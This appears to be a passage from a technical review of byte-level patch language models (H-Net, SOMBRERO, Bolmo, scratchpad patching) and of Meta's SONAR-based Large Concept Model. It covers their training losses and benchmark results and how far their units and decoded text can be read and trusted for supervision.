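H-Net passes only the vectors at boundary bytes to the main network and drops the rest. This works because the encoder learns to encode the surrounding context in the vectors that remain. Hwang and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors in each patch, taking their largest values, or combining them by cross-attention instead, but none of these methods did clearly better.

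Left to itself, the router might mark every byte, which saves no computation, or almost none, which loses information. Training therefore adds a penalty that depends on a target patch length of N bytes:

R = N/(N − 1) · ((N − 1)·F·G + (1 − F)(1 − G))

F is the share of bytes that the router marks, and G is the average of pₜ. With N = 6 and F equal to G, R has its minimum of 1 when the router marks one byte in six. It rises to 1.2 if the router marks no bytes and to 6 if it marks every byte. The penalty has a weight of only 0.03, so the model can miss the target. One-stage models with a target of 6 settled at 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per patch.

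A harder problem is that training works by small adjustments. It estimates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, but a slight change in pₜ usually leaves a yes-or-no decision as it was, so there is nothing to learn from. H-Net solves this by using the router's score a second time, as a mixing weight on the main network's output:

z̄ⱼ = Pⱼ · ẑⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) · z̄ⱼ₋₁

Here ẑⱼ is the main network's output for patch j, Pⱼ is the router's score at that boundary, and z̄ⱼ is the vector passed to the decoder. If Pⱼ is 1, the decoder gets only the patch's own output. If Pⱼ is 0.5, half of the mixture comes from earlier patches. A slight change in the score changes the mixture and hence the prediction, so training can work out whether to strengthen or weaken the boundary. When Hwang and colleagues removed this smoothing, patch lengths fluctuated severely during training and the model's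 predictions became much worse.

Smoothing also makes the decoder work from a blend of several patches wherever the router is unsure, though the main network still takes one step per patch. A list of boundaries would not show this blending unless it included the router's scores.

In H-Net, as in the Byte Latent Transformer, later text cannot move a boundary, because the boundary score at byte t depends only on the text up to and including that byte. H-Net's boundaries are easier to recompute because an investigator needs only the model itself, not a second network or a separately chosen entropy threshold.

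### Patches made of patches

The main network of an H-Net can itself be an H-Net, which groups patches into larger patches. With a target factor of 3 at each of two stages, the innermost network should take one step per 9 bytes, but the models Hwang and colleagues trained at two sizes averaged 7.0 and 6.9 bytes per step. In the passages they illustrate, the first stage marks spaces and the first few letters of each word, and the second forms words or short groups like "the backbone" and "such as".

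The second stage accounts for most of H-Net's advantage. At the larger size, a token model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 55.5 on seven tests. With the same data and computation, a one-stage H-Net averaged 56.2 and a two-stage H-Net 58.2. But a version of H-Net that cut at spaces and similar characters averaged 57.1, better than the one-stage model with learned boundaries, and predicted text slightly better, at 0.726 bits per byte against 0.728. For English, then, one stage of learned boundaries had no clear benefit over cutting at spaces and similar characters, which people can do by eye.

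Learning the boundaries helped more in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The two-stage model reached 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for a token model and 0.748 for the space rule. On program code, the learned boundaries and the space rule were nearly equal at 0.316, and both beat the token model's 0.338.

### Steering the boundaries

Hwang and colleagues judged H-Net's boundaries mainly by looking at examples. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure called boundary enrichment, which is the average surprisal of the bytes directly after a boundary position divided by the average surprisal of all bytes. Surprisal is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the byte that came next. A score of 1 means that boundaries are no more common before hard-to-predict bytes than elsewhere.

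H-Net scored only 1.19 at about 1 billion parameters, but its boundaries were not necessarily arbitrary. The measure uses only the byte immediately after the boundary position, so a router that reliably marked the first letter of a word, rather than the space before it, could score low even if its patches followed the words.

SOMBRERO, the model that Neitemeier and colleagues built from H-Net, changes the training in two main ways. First, it applies the smoothing at every byte, so the formula uses every byte's boundary score, whereas H-Net's formula uses only the scores that produce a boundary. Second, it adds a penalty of (1 − P − pₜ)², with a weight of 0.01, where P is the probability the model gives the correct next byte and pₜ is the boundary score. If P is 0.9, the penalty pulls the boundary score towards 0.1, and if P is 0.2, it pulls the score towards 0.8. The penalty applies only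 in training, since the correct next byte is unknown when the model generates text.

| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Boundary enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at every fifth byte, 1B | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| H-Net, 1B | 0.670 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with smoothing at every byte, 1B | 0.657 | 2.61 |
| SOMBRERO, 1B | 0.657 | 3.04 |
| H-Net, 2.2B | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| SOMBRERO, 2.2B | 0.613 | 3.13 |

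Nearly all the improvement in prediction came from the smoothing. The penalty moved boundaries towards hard bytes but hardly changed bits per byte. When the team added the penalty to the original H-Net, enrichment rose to 2.77 and bits per byte fell by 0.006 (the preprint's text gives 0.037, which does not match its table). At 2.2 billion parameters, the two models predicted text equally well although their boundaries differed considerably. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that larger encoders and decoders make it less important where the main network takes its steps.

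If quite different boundaries give the same performance, developers may be able to choose more interpretable ones, which would help with supervision, without losing much. Nobody in this line of work has trained a model with that aim.

Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, changed the target patch length and left the router as it was. H-Net keeps the target at 6 bytes throughout training, whereas they kept it at 5 for the first 60% and then raised it steadily to 6.5, so that the model learns on short patches before longer ones. Another rule raises the target by 5% whenever the average loss over 100 steps falls below 0.05. That rule probably never applied, because a typical result for models of this size on the same dataset is 0.73 bits per byte, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.5.

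Dang and colleagues report that their schedule gave steadier training and better final scores than a fixed target, in English and with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Part of the gain may come from extra computation. The scheduled target averages 5.3 bytes and stays below 6 for about 87% of the run, so the main network takes more steps on the same text than it would with a fixed target of 6.

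### Words, morphemes and stability

In English, H-Net's boundaries mostly follow words. Hwang and colleagues show this in example passages but give no percentage. They report no comparison with morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. They split "product" into "pro" and "duct" only in a diagram that explains the smoothing.

The only figures that compare languages are for patch length. With the same settings, the two-stage H-Net averaged 6.9 bytes per patch in English, 7.2 in code and 5.8 in Chinese, or just under two Chinese characters. It is not known whether those pairs of characters are words. On a set of school science questions, the 1-billion-parameter H-Net of Neitemeier and colleagues averaged 5.4 bytes per patch in both English and German, while SOMBRERO averaged 6.0 in English and 5.0 in German. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of models from China, differed more between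 the two languages, averaging 4.9 bytes per token in English and 3.6 in German.

There is less evidence on small edits. Hwang and colleagues removed some of the spaces from a passage and found that H-Net often still placed boundaries where the spaces had been. This suggests that the router doesn't rely only on spaces, but one passage isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

It is also unclear how closely boundaries would agree between two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Hwang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and the figures for SOMBRERO average over texts, not repeated runs. Indirect evidence suggests that boundaries change easily. Moving the smoothing to every byte more than doubled H-Net's enrichment at the same average patch length, and a larger H-Net scored 2.00, compared with 1.19 for the smaller one. A researcher who had worked out what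 one model's patches mean would probably have to check again for the next version, whereas a token list can stay the same when developers retrain the model.

### Byte models that copy a tokenizer's boundaries

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training the router to cut text where a tokenizer would. This is also the way to make a strong byte model with the least compute, because it reuses the main network of an existing token model.

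Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 into Bolmo in two stages. In the first, they froze the main network and trained new parts around it. The router learned to place boundaries where Olmo's tokenizer does, and the encoder learned to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as token embeddings after four layers of the main network. The decoder learned to give the bytes of each patch the same combined probability that Olmo gives the token. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on text.

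Bolmo's router reads one byte ahead, which lets it agree with the tokenizer at more than 99% of bytes, or at most about one disagreement per 23 tokens. A router that uses only past text cannot determine at the end of "flower" whether the word will continue as "flowers" or "flowerbed". It could cut only after reading the "b", which would produce the patch "flowerb". With one byte of lookahead, Bolmo can cut after "flower".

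Seeing one byte ahead is not always enough to predict where a tokenizer will cut. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps " applicant" whole but splits " applicable" into " app" and "licable", although the two words share their first seven letters. Hwang and colleagues faced this problem when they turned Llama 3.2 3B into an H-Net without any lookahead. Their router still matched more than 99.5% of the tokenizer's decisions, whereas cutting only at spaces would have matched less than 95%.

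A model cannot look ahead while it writes, because the next byte does not exist yet. Bolmo's decoder therefore chooses among 512 symbols, two for each byte value, one with a boundary after it and one without. This means Bolmo uses different mechanisms to place boundaries in text it reads and text it writes. If a log keeps only the bytes Bolmo wrote and somebody later feeds them back in, Bolmo may cut them differently than it did when writing. Storing one extra bit per byte would record the original boundaries. Token models have the same problem when somebody encodes their output again, and the remedy is similar.

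In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) divided the process into smaller steps and applied it to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. They first trained the encoder to reproduce the token model's embeddings, then trained the encoder and main network together to match the token model's predictions, and finally trained the router on its token boundaries. Without the first step, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, dropped from 70.7 to 31.2.

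After these steps, which took 30 billion bytes of text, the model read bytes but still wrote tokens. It scored an average of 1.26 points below the original Llama and 1.71 below Qwen. Bao and colleagues then replaced the token output with a byte decoder and trained on another 95 billion bytes, after which the gaps were 2.91 and 2.19 points. The intermediate model accepts raw bytes but still has an unembedding with a readable label for every row, which makes it interesting for transparency. Bao and colleagues treat it only as a step toward a full byte model.

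Converted models weaken the case against patches. Their boundaries come from a published token list, so a reader with the list can predict nearly all of them, which is impossible with H-Net's boundaries. The main network also seems to stay close to the original. When Minixhofer and colleagues added the weight changes from Olmo 3's instruction training to Bolmo, its score for following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the trained Olmo's 66.9%.

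### Computation that no longer follows the patches

In the models described so far, longer patches mean fewer steps of the main network, but more bytes depend on an old result from it, as most bytes in a Byte Latent Transformer patch do. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this patch lag and reduces it by letting the main network run in the middle of a patch.

These models measure the entropy of the next byte with a small output layer on the encoder. If the entropy exceeds a threshold inside a patch, the model combines the patch's bytes so far into a temporary vector, called a scratchpad, and runs the main network on it. The model then uses the result to predict the following bytes. Later patches have no access to the scratchpad, and the model discards it once a newer vector replaces it, so the memory needed for earlier text still depends only on the number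 of patches.

Zheng and colleagues tested scratchpads in models of about 2 billion parameters, with four ways of placing patch boundaries. With fixed patches of 16 bytes, scratchpads raised the average score on eight language tests from 48.0 to 54.2. A model that ran the main network on every byte scored 54.1, and a token model scored 55.9. On the programming test MBPP, scratchpads raised the score for fixed 8-byte patches from 24.1% to 32.1%, compared with 23.3% for the token model.

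Some of the smaller gains are less secure. With 4-byte patches, the language average rose by 3.3 points, but more than half of that came from a single test of yes-or-no questions on which similar models differed by up to 16 points. The team trained each model only once. Scratchpads also made training take 1.4 to 1.7 times as much computation. With equal training computation, scratchpads matched or improved results for three of the boundary rules but made H-Net's worse.

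With scratchpads, the differences between boundary rules became small, and even fixed-length patches did well. Zheng and colleagues conclude that patch models may suffer more from too little computation than from badly placed boundaries, which agrees with the 2.2-billion-parameter results for SOMBRERO. Fixed 8-byte patches help supervision because anyone can find their boundaries by counting, but with scratchpads the patches no longer show how often the main network ran. A patch may have had several scratchpads or none, and an operator can change the threshold after training.

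*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch model that learns its boundaries during training and has a second output head that predicts several bytes of a patch at once. The ordinary head supplies the first byte. The model then accepts further bytes from left to right as long as each has a probability of at least 0.9, with up to three candidates in the main experiments.

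In tests at 373 million parameters, this design gave one of the best combinations of speed and quality on instruction following, question answering and summarisation. On translation, slower models scored slightly higher. The model accepted between 46% and 52% of the proposed bytes. A competing design with a separate head for each future byte had a higher acceptance rate, 58% to 65%, but produced worse text, so a high rate reflected the heads' confidence rather than the quality of the text. The ordinary head does not check the accepted bytes afterwards. To reproduce an output exactly, an investigator would therefore need to know the acceptance threshold and the number of candidates as well as the text.

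### How patch models compare with token models

Most direct comparisons at small scale favour patches, but the margin depends on who ran the comparison and what they held equal. The averages below cover different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Source | Patch model | Patch average | Token average | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | 58.2 | 55.5 | Data and computation |
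| Neitemeier and colleagues | H-Net, one stage, 2.2B | 47.3 | 44.3 | Computation per byte |
| Neitemeier and colleagues | SOMBRERO, 2.2B | 46.3 | 44.3 | Computation per byte |
| Zheng and colleagues | H-Net boundaries, about 2B | 55.4 | 55.9 | Data |
| Zheng and colleagues | Boundaries at spaces, with scratchpads, about 2B | 56.2 | 55.9 | Data |
| Bao and colleagues | Converted Qwen 3 4B | 64.6 | 66.8 | Starting model |

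H-Net leads by about 3 points in the comparison by Neitemeier and colleagues. It trails slightly in the one by Zheng and colleagues, who rebuilt only its boundary method within their own architecture. The scratchpad model's lead of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, and the model does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per byte as the token model.

At 7 billion parameters, Bolmo comes close to Olmo 3 on most kinds of task. It scored 65.5 to Olmo 3's 66.3 on multiple-choice science questions, and 70.9 to 72.4 on questions that require a written answer. The gap was larger in mathematics, 48.9 to 55.3. Bolmo did much better on tests of spelling and characters, 75.1 to 56.0, partly because its training data included similar exercises. It also led in code, 40.7 to 39.5, but only because it more often found a correct program within 16 attempts. Olmo 3 was better on the first attempt on most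 of the coding tests.

Doing less arithmetic does not always make a model faster. Hwang and colleagues estimate that training H-Net can take up to twice as long as training an ordinary model. Bolmo generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average more than about 6.6 bytes, whereas Olmo's tokens average 4.4. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring running time instead of relying on counts of arithmetic operations.

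The patch models with learned boundaries in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, and the 2026 papers describe research models, not products. Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025 that leading models relied on tokens. This probably continued in 2026, at least in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, since users reported glitch tokens in both.

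## SONAR sentence vectors and the Large Concept Model

Unlike a patch, a sentence vector contains no text. Meta's Large Concept Model operates on sentence vectors of 1,024 numbers each. SONAR, an older Meta system, supplies both the encoder that makes these vectors and the decoder that turns them back into text, so SONAR's training determines how much of the original sentence the decoder can recover.

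### Training SONAR to keep the meaning

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from NLLB 1B, a 200-language translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. In an ordinary translation model, the decoder can use a separate vector for each token of the source sentence. SONAR's encoder also produces a vector per token, but then SONAR averages them into one. The decoder uses only this vector and the words it has already generated. The vector is a fixed-size bottleneck, with as many numbers for "Yes!" as for a forty-word sentence.

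Training minimised a sum of three errors:

L = L_MT + 0.1 · L_MSE + 0.01 · L_DAE

L_MT is the translation error, which is low if the decoder can write the sentence in another language. L_DAE is the denoising error, which is low if the decoder can restore the original sentence when the encoder receives a damaged version. L_MSE is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimizing it pulls translations together. L_MSE would be zero if every sentence had the same vector, but the other two terms prevent that.

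Duquenne and colleagues chose these weights after training several versions. They measured auto-encoding BLEU, the word overlap (from 0 to 100) between a sentence and the text recovered from its vector. They also measured how often a foreign sentence's vector was closer to another English sentence than to its translation. The English sentences included decoys in which a name, a number or a causal relation had been changed. The figures are averages over 200 languages.

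| Training | Auto-encoding BLEU | BLEU for translation into English | Search errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and squared error (weight 0.1) | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with a retrained decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

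When the team trained the model to copy sentences through the bottleneck as well as translate them, it recovered the wording almost completely, scoring 94.6. A single vector can therefore hold nearly all of a typical sentence. But that version no longer placed a sentence and its translations close together, and it translated into English much less well. SONAR loses wording because its designers chose a training objective that favors meaning over exact text.

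To recover sentences from their vectors more accurately, the team then froze the encoder, which kept the vectors unchanged, and trained only the decoder further. They picked random points between the vector of a sentence and the vector of its translation, and trained the decoder to write the translation from those points. This raised auto-encoding BLEU by 9.3 points.

One example is a long sentence about a Canadian professor of medicine who comments on diabetes research. The recovered text keeps the professor's name, the university, the city and the full title of the medical association, but it changes "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned", and "early days" to "early stages". These changes preserve the gist, but an investigator who needs the exact words can't rely on the recovered text.

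Duquenne and colleagues also caution that the decoder is itself a language model and may restore information that the vector lacks. If a vector kept "Dalhousie University" but not its location, the decoder could still supply "Halifax", so a plausible detail in the decoded text does not prove that the vector contained it.

SONAR's vectors are also less language-independent than they are meant to be. *Mimir* (Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile, 2026) compares English sentences with their counterparts in other languages, using 1,000 pairs per language. The average cosine similarity was below 0.90 for every language. Some pairs may be poor translations, since they were matched automatically from Wikipedia sentences.

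### From one sentence to the next

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to plan at a level above words and independently of any one language. A program splits the text into sentences, and the frozen SONAR encoder turns each sentence into a vector, called a concept. The main network predicts the next concept from those before it, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into text.

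The Large Concept Model team tested two sentence-splitting programs on 10,000 documents and found that SONAR recovered the text much less accurately when a sentence exceeded about 250 characters. They therefore capped the length of each unit and split longer sentences at the most likely break points, so some units are only parts of a sentence.

A sentence-vector model also has no special token to mark the end of a text. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", and generation stops when a predicted vector's cosine similarity to that sentence's vector exceeds 0.9. It also stops when two successive predictions are that similar, which keeps the model from repeating itself.

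The main network takes each predicted vector, not the decoded words, as context for predicting the next one. An operator could decode the same vectors into French instead of English, or not decode them at all, without changing how the model continues. A transcript therefore records exactly what a user read, but the model did not compute on that text. The second premise of the argument against learned units, that tokens in a log are the units of computation, does not hold here. Tokens are used only inside SONAR, whose encoder takes them as input and whose decoder outputs them.

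The design shortens the sequence considerably because one vector replaces a whole sentence, which Barrault and colleagues assume to be 10 to 20 tokens long. They count fewer arithmetic operations for a Large Concept Model than for Llama 2 7B, except when sentences have fewer than about ten tokens.

### Why regression predicts an average

The simplest version, Base-LCM, is a transformer that outputs one vector. Training minimises its squared distance from the vector of the sentence that really came next:

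loss = ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖²

Here xₙ is the true next vector and x̂ₙ is the prediction based on x₁ through xₙ₋₁. This is regression, which works well if the context nearly determines the next vector, but most texts could continue in many ways.

Suppose that a story has reached "Tom opened the door." and that two continuations are equally likely: "The room was empty.", with vector a, and "Tom's sister was waiting inside.", with vector b. If the model predicts a vector c, its expected loss is

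½‖c − a‖² + ½‖c − b‖²

Choosing a or b gives an expected loss of ½‖a − b‖². Choosing the midpoint, (a + b)/2, gives ¼‖a − b‖², which is half as much and the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model towards the average of the two vectors, although there may be no sentence at that point. A token model does not have this problem, because it can give two continuations a probability of 50% each and the software then picks one. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts vectors for groups of tokens, gives a related reason for avoiding direct regression, which is that the model could output arbitrary vectors.

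### Drawing one continuation out of noise

Diffusion, a method known mainly from image generators, can choose a single continuation. In training, a program adds noise to the true next vector x⁰:

xᵗ = αₜ · x⁰ + σₜ · ε, where αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

ε is a vector of random numbers, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy vector, the value of t and the preceding sentences, and has to recover the clean vector. Its loss is

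‖x⁰ − μ(xᵗ, t, context)‖²

where μ is the network's estimate. To generate a sentence, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in 40 steps.

The loss is still a squared error, so each estimate is still an average, but the sentences it averages over change from step to step. At the start, the noise contains no information about the next sentence, so the estimate lies somewhere in the middle of all plausible continuations. After a few steps, the partly cleaned vector is closer to some continuations than to others, so the next estimate weights those more heavily. In the example, the random numbers determine whether the process ends near the empty room or near Tom's sister.

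Barrault and colleagues strengthen the influence of the context with a technique called guidance. During training, they hide the preceding sentences about 15% of the time, so the network also learns what sentences look like in general. During generation, they combine the two directions in which the vector could move:

(1 − γ) · ∇ log p(x) + γ · ∇ log p(x | context)

Here ∇ log p is the direction in which a vector's probability rises fastest. With the paper's usual setting of γ = 3, the program takes three times the direction computed with context and subtracts twice the direction computed without it. Higher values of γ made sentences fit the preceding text better but also repeat more of it.

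Of the two diffusion designs, the one-tower model uses a single 32-layer transformer to process the context and remove the noise. The two-tower model uses a 5-layer network to process the context and a separate 13-layer network to remove the noise.

### Building a vector from codebooks

The third approach replaces each vector with a series of choices from fixed lists, by a method called residual quantization. A codebook is a list of vectors. The program finds the entry in the first codebook that is nearest to the sentence vector x, subtracts it, finds the entry in the second codebook that is nearest to the remainder, and so on:

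r₁ = x, rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − cₖ, x ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆₄

where cₖ is the entry nearest to rₖ in codebook k. Barrault and colleagues built 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each from 15 million English sentences. The first entries give a rough position and the later ones refine it.

The model starts with a vector of zeros and adds one entry after another. In one version, Quant-LCM-d, it gives a probability to each of the 8,192 entries, much as a token model does for its list. In the other, Quant-LCM-c, it predicts the remainder r̂ as a vector and draws entry cᵢ with probability

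p(cᵢ) = exp(−β‖cᵢ − r̂‖²) / Σₖ exp(−β‖cₖ − r̂‖²)

so entries close to r̂ are the most likely. A larger β makes the draw less random. Either way, the model has to pick particular entries, and each pick narrows down the continuation.

Even with all 64 codebooks, text decoded from the quantized vectors reached only about 70% of the auto-encoding BLEU score of text decoded from the original vectors. Retraining the decoder on quantized vectors improved the score.

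Quantization brings back a fixed list of 524,288 entries, but it does not make the units readable. An entry from the fortieth codebook is a small correction to the sum of the 39 entries before it, and unlike a token, it has no corresponding text.

### What the two distances measure

To compare the designs, Barrault and colleagues trained five models of about 1.6 billion parameters on the same educational web pages. They then gave each model the true beginning of a document and compared its predicted vector with that of the true next sentence. They used two distances:

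ℓ₂ = ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖

ℓ₂-r = ‖encode(decode(x̂ₙ)) − xₙ‖

The first is the direct distance. The second is the round-trip distance, for which SONAR decodes the prediction into text and re-encodes it before the comparison.

Two other measures in the table help interpret the distances. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in a batch that lie farther from the prediction than the true next sentence does. The gain from context is how much more probable the decoded sentence is under GPT-2, per token, when GPT-2 also receives the ten preceding sentences. These results are for C4, a collection of web text. The last column comes from a later test in which the models wrote stories after instruction training, and a separate model rated the stories' coherence from 0 to 1. A token model with 1.4 billion parameters was included only in that test.

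| Model | Direct distance | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Gain from context | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| One-tower diffusion | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Two-tower diffusion | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 0.359 | 0.704 |
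| Token model | – | – | – | – | 0.984 |

Regression has the lowest direct distance, 0.204, because training minimises its square. After the round trip, this distance rises to 0.261. Two-tower diffusion has the same round-trip distance, barely changed from its direct distance of 0.265. Barrault and colleagues think that the regression model predicts averages that match no real sentence. SONAR's decoder still has to produce a sentence, and that sentence's vector differs from the predicted one. A large difference between the two distances is therefore a sign that the decoded text may not represent the prediction.

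A small difference is not an all-clear. Both distances end at the true next sentence, and neither compares the prediction with its own decoded text. The distance that matters for supervision is

d = ‖encode(decode(x̂ₙ)) − x̂ₙ‖

and the published averages only limit its range. By the triangle inequality, the average of d is at least the difference between the other two averages and at most their sum. That puts it between 0.057 and 0.465 for regression and between 0.004 and 0.526 for two-tower diffusion. The diffusion model's text may match its vectors almost perfectly or quite badly, and these figures cannot settle which.

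The distances are also a poor guide to the quality of the text. Regression and two-tower diffusion have the same round-trip distance, but their stories scored 0.482 and 0.938 for coherence. A good continuation counts as an error if it differs from the true one. With two-tower diffusion, about a quarter of the other sentences in the batch were closer to the prediction than the true next sentence was. In another experiment, training the two-tower model on a wider range of noise levels raised the direct distance from 0.265 to 0.307, yet contrastive accuracy improved from 75.4% to 80.3% and the round-trip distance hardly changed (0.261 to 0.265).

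Distances in this space also reflect features other than meaning. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), a study on decoding speech from brain recordings, shows that SONAR vectors form separate regions by sentence length, so two sentences may lie far apart partly because their lengths differ.

Musacchio and colleagues report that Meta released the training code for the Large Concept Model but not the trained model. They trained their own two-tower model with 1.6 billion parameters on 46 languages. Its round-trip distances were consistently lower than its direct ones, and they conclude that the decoder can produce coherent sentences from the model's vectors. The result is consistent with that conclusion but has the same limitation as Meta's, because both distances are measured from the true next sentence.

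The designs ranked in the same order in a test outside Meta. For *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) used Meta's code to retrain the regression and two-tower diffusion versions on simple children's stories. With GPT-4o as the grader, their largest regression model scored 2.1 for grammar, the largest diffusion model 3.9 and the largest token model 9.1. The gap between diffusion and tokens is much wider than in Meta's story test, where the two were nearly equal in coherence.

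### Results at 7 billion parameters

Barrault and colleagues scaled up the two-tower design, which needs less memory for long contexts than the one-tower design. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142.4 billion sentences. After instruction training, it summarized news articles from the CNN DailyMail and XSum collections.

Word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) runs from 0 to 100. Copying is the overlap in three-word sequences between the article and the summary. The other three scores are average probabilities from trained classifiers. Fluency is the probability that a sentence is acceptable English. Support is the probability that the article backs up everything in the summary, and coverage is the probability that the summary captures the main ideas.

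| Collection and writer | Word overlap | Copying | Fluency | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail, Large Concept Model | 36.47 | 0.177 | 0.767 | 0.723 | 0.459 |
| CNN DailyMail, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.97 | 0.248 | 0.973 | 0.763 | 0.692 |
| CNN DailyMail, human | 100 | 0.170 | 0.850 | 0.683 | 0.586 |
| XSum, Large Concept Model | 23.71 | 0.106 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.284 |
| XSum, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.35 | 0.186 | 0.941 | 0.687 | 0.658 |
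| XSum, human | 100 | 0.108 | 0.987 | 0.352 | 0.418 |

The Large Concept Model beat Llama on word overlap and copied about as little as the human writers. Its sentences scored much lower for fluency, at 0.767 against Llama's 0.973 on CNN DailyMail, and its summaries missed more of the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues note that the human summaries also scored below Llama's and suggest that the classifiers favour text from language models. That may explain part of the gap on CNN DailyMail, but it does not explain the fluency gap on XSum, where the human summaries scored highest, at 0.987, and the Large Concept Model scored lowest.

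Fluency fell further when the model had to write more freely. It scored 0.474 when expanding CNN DailyMail summaries into longer texts, compared with 0.844 for Llama. Garbled sentences are also harder to diagnose than in a token model, because a reader can't tell from the text whether the main network predicted a poor vector or the decoder handled a good one badly.

When documents of about 5,000 words were summarized to 5% of their length, the model's word overlap was 26.88, ahead of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B but well below Llama's 37.67. But its summaries scored higher than Llama's on the classifier's measure of how well the source supports them, at 0.628 against 0.488.

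The model's strongest result was summarising texts in languages it had not trained on. It had trained only on English, but could work in the others because SONAR encodes and decodes 200 languages. Its word-overlap score was above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Across the six test languages that Llama officially supports, it averaged 20.2 against Llama's 19.7. Nearly all of that lead comes from English, where the scores were 23.5 and 20.7. In the other five, which include French and Hindi, both models averaged about 19.5, which is still a considerable achievement for a model trained only on English.

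The team also tried adding an explicit plan by training a one-tower model to predict, at each paragraph break, a vector describing the topic of the text to come. Llama 3.1 8B generated the topic descriptions for about 320 million training paragraphs. Llama's average coherence rating for the resulting stories rose from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5, which was a small but statistically significant gain. SONAR can decode the plan, so a reader could in principle see a paragraph's topic before the model generates the paragraph.

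### Fragile sentences

A model that predicts vectors will never hit the intended point exactly, so it matters how the decoded text changes when a vector is slightly off. Barrault and colleagues measured this by adding noise to the vectors of real sentences. Let w be a piece of text and x its SONAR vector. For a noise level α between 0 and 1 and a random vector ε, the disturbed vector and its text are

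x(α, ε) = denormalize(√(1 − α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε)

w(α, ε) = decode(x(α, ε))

Normalizing subtracts the median from each of the 1,024 values and divides by the spread of that value across many sentences, so the noise affects all of them on a similar scale. At α = 0.1, the original vector has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. At α = 0.5, both have a weight of about 0.71. The fragility of the text is then

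fragility(w) = −E[score(w, w(α, ε))]

where E is the average over noise levels and random vectors, and the score says how similar the two texts are. The minus sign makes fragility high when similarity is low. The team used two scores: auto-encoding BLEU, which compares words, and the cosine similarity of the two texts according to mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR, which is more tolerant of paraphrase.

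The test covered 50 million text fragments, each at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as noise increased, which suggests that the wording changes before the meaning does. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and length mattered much more than it does in encoding and decoding without noise. Splitting a sentence does not always help, because a cut in the wrong place can produce two fragile pieces.

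Barrault and colleagues found that the most fragile 5% were mostly links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that switches between languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. SONAR often recovers links and numbers surprisingly well from an undisturbed vector, but when a model has to predict the vector, a small error may turn one number into another. The researchers warn that this can easily make generated sentences factually inaccurate.

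These are also the details an investigator is most likely to need exactly, such as an account number, a web address or a dose. A wrong digit leaves the sentence fluent, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it. In one test by Dragunov and colleagues, a related model had to find numbers in a long text and reproduce them. Training the decoder along with the main network raised its accuracy from 21.6% to 41%.

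The fragility score is better for ranking sentences than for predicting how often a model will make such mistakes. It averages over noise levels up to 0.9, where little of the original vector remains, and random noise may not resemble a model's errors. In a separate experiment, the team gave fragile sentences less weight in training. Contrastive accuracy on C4 rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, but the gain from context fell slightly. This weighting also makes the model learn less from texts with links and numbers.

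### One vector, two decoders

For the fragility test, Barrault and colleagues trained a second English decoder on vectors with added random noise, so that it would learn to decode imperfect ones. They kept the encoder the same and measured auto-encoding BLEU for both decoders on unaltered vectors from four collections.

| Decoder | Flores | CNN DailyMail | Gutenberg | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
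| Retrained with noise | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

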